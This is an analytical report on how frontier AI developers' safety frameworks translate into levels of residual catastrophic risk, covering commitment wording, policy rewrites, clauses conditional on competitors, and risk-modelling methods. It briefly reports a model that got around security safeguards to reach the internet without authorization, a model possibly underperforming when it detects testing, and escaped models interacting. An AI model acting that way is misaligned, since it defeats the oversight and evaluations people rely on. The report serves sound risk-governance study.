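Some commitments are promises to reach an outcome. OpenAI says it will not release High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The company can choose how to reduce the risks, but it must reduce them sufficiently before release.

Other commitments are promises to take a particular measure. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers." The minimum standard is an earlier version of the safeguard, so if attackers became much better at getting around such classifiers, Anthropic could keep the promise while the risk rose.

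Developers also promise to follow procedures. OpenAI promises that before release, "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", a set of automated tests. Staff then send a write-up of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff. This promise is easy to check, at least for people inside the company, but it doesn't determine what the group will recommend.

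Finally, some promises are only to pursue a goal. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and calls its contents "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It does promise to grade its own progress publicly, so it could miss the goals without breaking a promise as long as it published the grades.

A company directly states how much risk it will accept only when it makes a promise about an outcome. In a hypothetical example, four developers each have a model that would create a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe without safeguards.

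- One promises to keep the chance below 1 in 100,000. If it keeps its word, that is the most the residual risk can be.
- Another promises to install a filter. If the filter prevents nine in ten catastrophes, the residual risk is 1 in 10,000, but an analyst has to get the "nine in ten" from tests of the filter, since the promise doesn't include it.
- A developer that promises only to test the model and report the results to a committee leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000 unless someone acts on them.
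- A developer that promises only to work towards a better filter also leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000 until it has one, however hard it tries.

The real promises about outcomes are much less definite than the one in this example. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" implies a limit but doesn't specify it. An analyst can infer something about the limit from the models OpenAI releases, but that would measure the company's conduct instead of its promise.

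A single sentence can also contain more than one kind of statement. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation on known biological and chemical weapons, but it commits only to maintaining its protections, not to that outcome. Under full compliance, an analyst should assume the protections are in place and estimate separately how well they work.

### How much the wording leaves open

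The most detailed assessment of these commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides how much to accept, how it reduces them, and how it governs these decisions.

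The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, for 780 scores in all, and gave a quotation and an explanation with each. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere came last at 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so readers might want to check G42's score against the published explanations. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the 2026 rewrite.

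SaferAI scored only what each company had written in its framework, not its other publications or unpublished practices, so the study suits the full-compliance assumption. This also explains why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which used a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind lost marks in SaferAI's study partly because it relied more on discretionary wording.

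A company that matched the best score among its peers on each criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk and deciding how much to accept. An estimate of implied risk depends most on this last area, which is the weakest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published a probability or severity for the risks it had identified.

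These scores don't measure whether a company's thresholds are adequate. A company can score well for setting a clear threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But the findings about wording don't depend on it.

They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that says it "may" pause can keep that commitment without pausing. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Companies also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Outsiders therefore can't predict what a company will do, judge whether it would be enough, or tell afterwards whether the company kept its promise.

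OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved its safeguards, and then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In one set of tests, in which people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

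That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards to catch some of what the model doesn't refuse. But the framework contains no figure to compare 91.5% with. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. An outsider who thought the remaining risk was too high could criticize OpenAI's decision but would struggle to show that the company had broken a commitment.

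It is just as hard to say exactly what the promised halt required. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned training run but continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations. Whether it was allowed to continue that work depends on whether "might have reached" was enough to require a halt, and whether OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, which would have ended the halt.

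An analyst could handle vague wording by calculating the implied risk twice. A strict reading would count only what a company must do to keep its word, so "may consider pausing" would count for nothing. A generous reading would assume that the company used its discretion as a cautious person would expect. The difference between the two results would show how much of the apparent safety depends on trusting the companies' judgment. UNEP similarly reports warming with and without conditional pledges, although analysts can look up the conditions on those pledges.

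### When a developer can rewrite its promises

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives reasons for many of the changes. Some changes strengthened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust is meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance.

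Other changes made the promises easier to keep. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the deadline encouraged rushed tests, and the new version of its policy extended it to six months. The extension may well have been an improvement, but tests that missed the old deadline by three days would easily meet the new one. In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

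The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy matters most for estimating implied risk. As Anthropic describes it, the earlier policy committed the company to an outcome, which was to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The new version moved the most ambitious standards into recommendations for the industry and left Anthropic bound mainly to measures and procedures.

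Other developers have changed their promises too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A model xAI had released the month before exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document", and in August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise it again.

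It is better to define "fully honored" as each developer keeping indefinitely to the version of its framework in force on a particular date, say December 31, 2026. If the term meant following whichever version is current, a company could avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, and the estimate could not cover future years because nobody knows what later versions will contain. Repeating the estimate a year later with the new texts would show whether the implied risk had risen because a company had weakened its framework, just as Climate Action Tracker can show how much projected warming rises when it removes the American targets.

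Treating the frameworks' texts as fixed can make some promises look stronger than they are. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level would keep the risk from its most dangerous models very low if the halt lasted. But the halt ends when the company specifies adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. An analyst should therefore treat the halt as temporary and base estimates of the later risk on the safeguards OpenAI has promised for Critical models. The 2025 framework requires those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't set a standard for them.

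## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Even if an analyst uses the wording of every framework as of one date, full compliance may not imply a single level of risk. Anthropic promises stronger safeguards in some situations if its competitors have them too. OpenAI and others reserve the right to weaken theirs if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. All the developers could therefore keep their commitments and end up with either strong safeguards or weak ones.

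### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework turned its most ambitious standards into recommendations for the industry. Anthropic treats reducing AI risk as a collective action problem because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

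Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Evidence this uncertain is unlikely to persuade competitors or governments to act. Some of the old policy's safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

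According to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's old policy had it start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower under an escape clause if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Both policies require Anthropic to have strong safeguards if every competitor has them, and both let it go without if a competitor has built a dangerous model that lacks them. When Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, but the new one requires only Anthropic's own plan. This could happen often, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

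### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic describes three scenarios in an appendix to its policy. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, which might happen quickly. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

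In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make this kind of argument. Anthropic then promises to reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay its own models as needed until it can.

The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

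Suppose Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models, Anthropic isn't in the lead, and only three of the competitors have strong safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because one requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the other requires all of its competitors to have strong safeguards. If the fourth competitor adopted strong safeguards too, Anthropic would have to match them or delay its models. The implied risk from Anthropic's models can therefore depend on the least careful company near the frontier, which may have no framework.

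Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. On a strict reading, that commits it to nothing.

The policy also has rules about marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's model adds to that from models others have already released. Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly because its own models add little to a high level of risk across the industry. If so, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It could therefore comply fully with the policy by telling the public that the risk was high and still going ahead.

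### Permission to weaken safeguards

OpenAI's provision works in the opposite direction. Its April 2025 framework, as quoted by GovAI, lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that its own change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

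GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen organizations with frameworks (the twelve companies that had them and Shanghai AI Lab) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind may lower its security levels if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model helps people more than existing tools, which might include other companies' models. GovAI also counted Anthropic among the six because of its old escape clause.

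Meta makes the comparison part of the threshold itself. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a competitor each release a model that could guide someone through the same attack, and the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. The attacker could use either model, so neither would reach the critical threshold if both companies used Meta's definition.

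GovAI gives a legal analogy in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, and GovAI thinks AI companies could face similar claims.

### Two outcomes that both count as full compliance

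In a hypothetical example, two developers promise to keep strong safeguards only while comparable rivals do. With strong safeguards, each creates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, or about 0.2% together. A third developer then releases a similar model with weak safeguards. The first two respond by weakening theirs, as their promises allow. The annual risk from each rises to 1%, so their combined risk rises tenfold to about 2%.

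These totals leave out the third developer. If its model also carries a 1% annual risk, the overall risk is about 1.2% while the other two keep their safeguards and about 3% once they drop them. The careless release accounts for 1 percentage point of the increase from 0.2% to 3%, and the clauses account for the other 1.8.

The risk might not fall again even if the third developer withdrew its model. Each of the other two would still have the other as a comparable rival with weak safeguards, so neither would have to restore its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would help, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other and so couldn't both justify weak safeguards by citing each other.

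An AI developer's pledge often depends on what another company that has made a pledge does, and that company's conduct may depend on the first company's. An analyst therefore can't assess each developer's pledge separately and then add up the results. Conditional climate pledges are easier to add up because they usually depend on money from abroad, which doesn't change other countries' targets.

The calculation therefore needs a low and a high estimate of the risk. In the low estimate, no developer weakens its safeguards because of a competitor, and Anthropic has to match its competitors' strong safeguards. In the high estimate, at least one developer near the frontier has weak safeguards, and the others do as little as their clauses allow. The analyst would need both estimates under a strict reading of vague promises and under a generous one, for a total of four.

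The high variant is plausible. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights and have no safety framework. If they keep releasing models with weak safeguards, one of those models could meet the main condition of OpenAI's clause within about a year of OpenAI's own model reaching a threshold. OpenAI would still have to show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

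### When weaker safeguards raise the total risk

In the example above, dropping the safeguards raises the overall risk from 1.2% to 3%. A developer might object that this counts the same attackers more than once. If anyone planning an attack can use the third developer's model, the overall risk is about 1% whatever the other two do, so their strong safeguards barely reduce it.

GovAI accepts that this reasoning is intuitive but doubts its assumptions. The reasoning holds only if attackers know that the unprotected model exists and what it can do, can easily switch to it, and gain no advantage from using two weakly protected models together instead of one. Switching may be hard if they would need to run a downloaded model on their own computers. GovAI considers the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. It doesn't estimate how often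 any of them fails, so an analyst would still need to find out how much of the misuse risk overlaps.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, because each model could escape human control by itself. In GovAI's example, one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second model like it could double the probability. Escaped models might also interact, for instance by exchanging code. For these risks, the 3% figure is closer to the truth and could be too low.

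A developer also has to judge its competitor correctly. It has to determine whether the competitor's model has crossed a threshold, which developers struggle to do even for their own models, and assess safeguards that the competitor may be keeping secret. A company under commercial pressure is likely to err in the direction that saves it money.

Even if every judgment were accurate, many small increases could add up. Suppose ten companies each relax one safeguard and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. Each company can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they add about one percentage point. GovAI also worries that a single company could abandon its safeguards and the rest would follow at once to avoid falling behind.

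### The argument over Anthropic's new policy

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy and has defended it at length, thinks the old one distorted the company's judgment. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant an expensive pause, staff had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He prefers goals that are ambitious and achievable, because people at the company work to meet them.

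He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would make anyone safer. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. He has never believed that voluntary policies could keep the risk very low without government help.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. They thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning because it is costly, and that a report admitting high risk won't get the same reaction. Other companies might weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reports. They add that Anthropic could have promised more on its own at little cost, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

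They became more positive partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They concluded it was better to be honest about what the company would do.

This is a good reason to prefer the new policy, but it doesn't affect the implied risk, which is calculated as if Anthropic would have kept its old promise. On that assumption, the rewrite increases the implied risk wherever the old policy would have required a pause and the escape clause wouldn't have applied. If the distorted judgment Karnofsky describes had made staff slow to recognize that a model had crossed a threshold, the old policy would look safer in the calculation than it was in practice.

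Others reject the idea that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices (Amodei, 2026). He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them doesn't make up for encouraging that race. The disagreement is largely about what competitors would do if Anthropic slowed down, which a safety framework can't settle.

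### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Anthropic has since slowed down to some extent. Amodei announced on November 30 that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Ortutay reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

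Anthropic's training delay is only a partial test of what a developer does when its rivals haven't acted, because OpenAI also slowed down that autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic slowed down without such an incident prompting it.

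Amodei called the six-week pretraining pause "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders cannot easily check.

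According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It will try, on its own, waiting 14 days before using a significantly better model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants lawmakers to require every developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout.

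Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. Under the definition of full compliance used here, they don't reduce the implied risk, because Anthropic could reverse them without breaking its framework. But they suggest that the high variant may be too pessimistic about how Anthropic would behave.

### The legal obstacle to promising together

If developers could make binding promises to one another, they could rule out the high variant, at least among themselves. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to be careful about promising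 to do something only if their competitors do it too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged the problem the same month. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether it followed its safety practices. If its competitors did the same, the evaluators could provide the "strong evidence" about rivals' safeguards that Anthropic's promises require, without the companies negotiating with each other.

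## Turning one framework into a level of residual risk

Once an analyst has determined which safeguards a developer would have in place, under one reading of its framework and one assumption about its competitors, they can estimate how much risk would remain. AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so the analyst first has to choose one.

### Choosing a unit

A natural way to measure residual risk is the annual probability that a developer's models cause an event above a severity cut-off, meaning the level of harm, in deaths or money, that counts as catastrophic. For example, a developer's models might have a 0.1% chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The same measure can be used for pandemics, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

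The main alternative is expected annual harm, the average harm per year with each possible event weighted by its probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare developers' thresholds. Expected harm has the advantage of giving larger disasters more weight, whereas a cut-off of 1,000 deaths treats a disaster that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million as equally bad. A 1% annual chance of the first and a 0.001% annual chance of the second both come to 100 expected deaths a year.

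But expected harm also includes many small harms. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to one of the most capable models of April 2026 could add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. About 73% of that would come from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. Hardly any of these attacks are close to catastrophic, so a developer could have a high expected harm but be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also calculate expected harm in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), but acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

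### How the cut-off changes the answer

Official definitions of catastrophe vary widely. OpenAI's main framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI also uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in the framework it wrote to comply with such laws, so its own two thresholds differ by a factor of roughly 40 in deaths and 200 in money. Anthropic's main policy describes catastrophe in words, without a numerical threshold.

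*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The median estimate was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly.

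If the risk were the same every year, 62% by 2050 would be about 4% a year, and 5% would be about 0.2% a year. The same experts' annual figures for the same technology would therefore differ by a factor of about 20 depending on the cut-off, or nearly 100 with slow progress.

A low cut-off also includes harms that developers never promised to prevent. The forecasters most often associated the smaller event with cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Frameworks cover cyberattacks, but they contain little about a faulty control system at a power station or a drone that hits the wrong building.

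OpenAI's higher cut-off is a reasonable default, since developers wrote their thresholds with disasters of roughly that scale in mind. Publishing the probability at several cut-offs would be even better, because readers who care mainly about extinction could then find the figure they need.

Developers rarely use such a unit. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks" (Bengio and colleagues). Murray and colleagues point out that developers measure a model's abilities and not the risk itself, so they can't tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient. An analyst therefore has to estimate the probability some other way.

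### Reading a tolerance out of the wording

The easiest method needs only the framework. The analyst looks for a promise about outcomes, notes how the developer defines a catastrophe, and tries to infer what probability of catastrophe the developer would accept.

OpenAI's legal framework comes closest to supplying what this method needs. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimize the risk. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. OpenAI may therefore already have figures close to the ones an analyst wants, but the framework includes neither the estimates nor the acceptable levels.

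An analyst can learn more from a framework's capability thresholds than from its adjectives. A model just below a threshold needs no additional safeguards, so the developer can release it with whatever risk it carries. Suppose such a model would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability of a deadly epidemic. The developer has then accepted an increase of up to 0.5 points, whatever it writes about minimizing risk. To find the risk tolerance that a threshold implies, the analyst has to estimate the risk from a model just below it.

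Anterola and colleagues do something similar for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's describe what a model can do, so they translate a capability threshold like OpenAI's into annual harm, which gives the $67.9 billion. They then calculate that a developer wanting to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were open to the public. The $1 billion comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total.

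The method fails when a developer doesn't mean its words literally. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic admitted that on a literal reading many existing models already gave significant help. It said this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording. An analyst who read the text literally would have concluded that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, though the company considered it uncrossed.

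A framework is also hard to interpret when it doesn't address a risk. In one test, a model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic chose to withhold the model from general release anyway. An analyst who assumes only full compliance can't count that decision because the policy didn't require it, so Anthropic's implied risk from cyberattacks would be that of a very capable model with no promised safeguards.

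### Multiplying through an attack

A scenario model estimates the risk from the ground up. In a project run by SaferAI, Murray and colleagues built nine for different kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

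They break the chance of success down further. An attacker might have to get into a network, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and then steal or encrypt data. Each step has its own probability, given that the previous one succeeded, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance.

In a made-up example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. With AI, 120 groups each attempt 15 attacks a year, 8% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1.1 million. The expected harm more than triples, to about $158 million a year, even though no single factor has doubled.

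Murray and colleagues took the starting values, which assume no AI, from threat intelligence and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, they used scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They asked experts how many attackers there would be, and how often each step would succeed, if attackers had a model that could solve every problem up to a given one.

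The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The nine gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the project, reports that this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from the ranges to get a distribution for the total.

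AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that the tools of the day would hinder skilled attackers. They also point to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the starting data had, an artefact of the method that pulled the averages down.

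The simulated experts also tended to give lower figures. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. One human expert, however, seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers.

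These results are also out of date. When Murray and colleagues ran the models, the best AI solved 55% of Cybench. By mid-2026 the best score was about 93%. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as a measure because scores were so high that it no longer distinguished between the best models.

### From expected harm to residual risk

To get a level of residual risk from a scenario model, an analyst has to convert expected harm into a probability of catastrophe and account for the safeguards.

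In the made-up example, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 50 to 144 a year. If one successful attack in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 0.5% to 1.4%. If one in 1,000 does, the chance rises from about 5% to 13%. The result depends heavily on how often a successful attack becomes a catastrophe, and there is very little evidence about that. Murray and colleagues asked their experts about average harm, but think it would be better to model extreme outcomes separately.

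They also left out safeguards. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, on the grounds that determined people can still get around the safeguards of leading models. To adjust their pre-safeguard risk figures, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets access to the dangerous ability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also treats this probability as a separate factor for one step of an attack.

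Suppose, in the version with one catastrophe per 10,000 successes, the developer's filters prevent nine in ten of the additional attacks. There is also a 5% chance that thieves steal the model's weights and publish them, in which case the filters prevent nothing. AI would add about 0.93 percentage points to the annual risk without safeguards and about 0.14 with them, which is the residual risk. If the chance of theft were 30%, the residual risk would be about 0.34. An analyst who reads a vague security promise generously might assume the 5% chance, and one who reads it strictly might assume 30%, so the wording of a single clause could more than double the result.

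*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes treating safeguards as a delay instead of a barrier. A novice who must get around the filters for each dangerous request gets fewer answers per month, so the analyst estimates how long an attempt would take and how likely it is to succeed in that time. Multiplying that likelihood by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the annual risk after safeguards. This approach has the advantage that testers can measure delay, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because AI has made success look possible.

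For biological weapons, the multiplication is simple, but the numbers that go into it are very hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Models already help a lot with planning, but some later stages need physical materials and practical skill. A very low chance of success at any one of these keeps the overall chance low.

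This is less reassuring if attackers have several ways through a stage. If there are three independent ways to acquire an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Estimating the whole stage at 10% would then understate the overall risk almost threefold. Laboratory automation may also be making the physical stages easier.

Tests of how much models help are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. The newer model might also have detected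 that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a figure for biology. Analysts can check cybercrime estimates against thousands of incidents a year, but there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* still attempts an estimate, using a six-factor model that runs from the number of people with the means and intent to the number who might die. The model draws on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and forecasts.

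### Asking experts for the probability

Some researchers skip the multiplication and ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

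The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI had various abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

A separate set of questions about safeguards is the most useful for estimating residual risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their filters, and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

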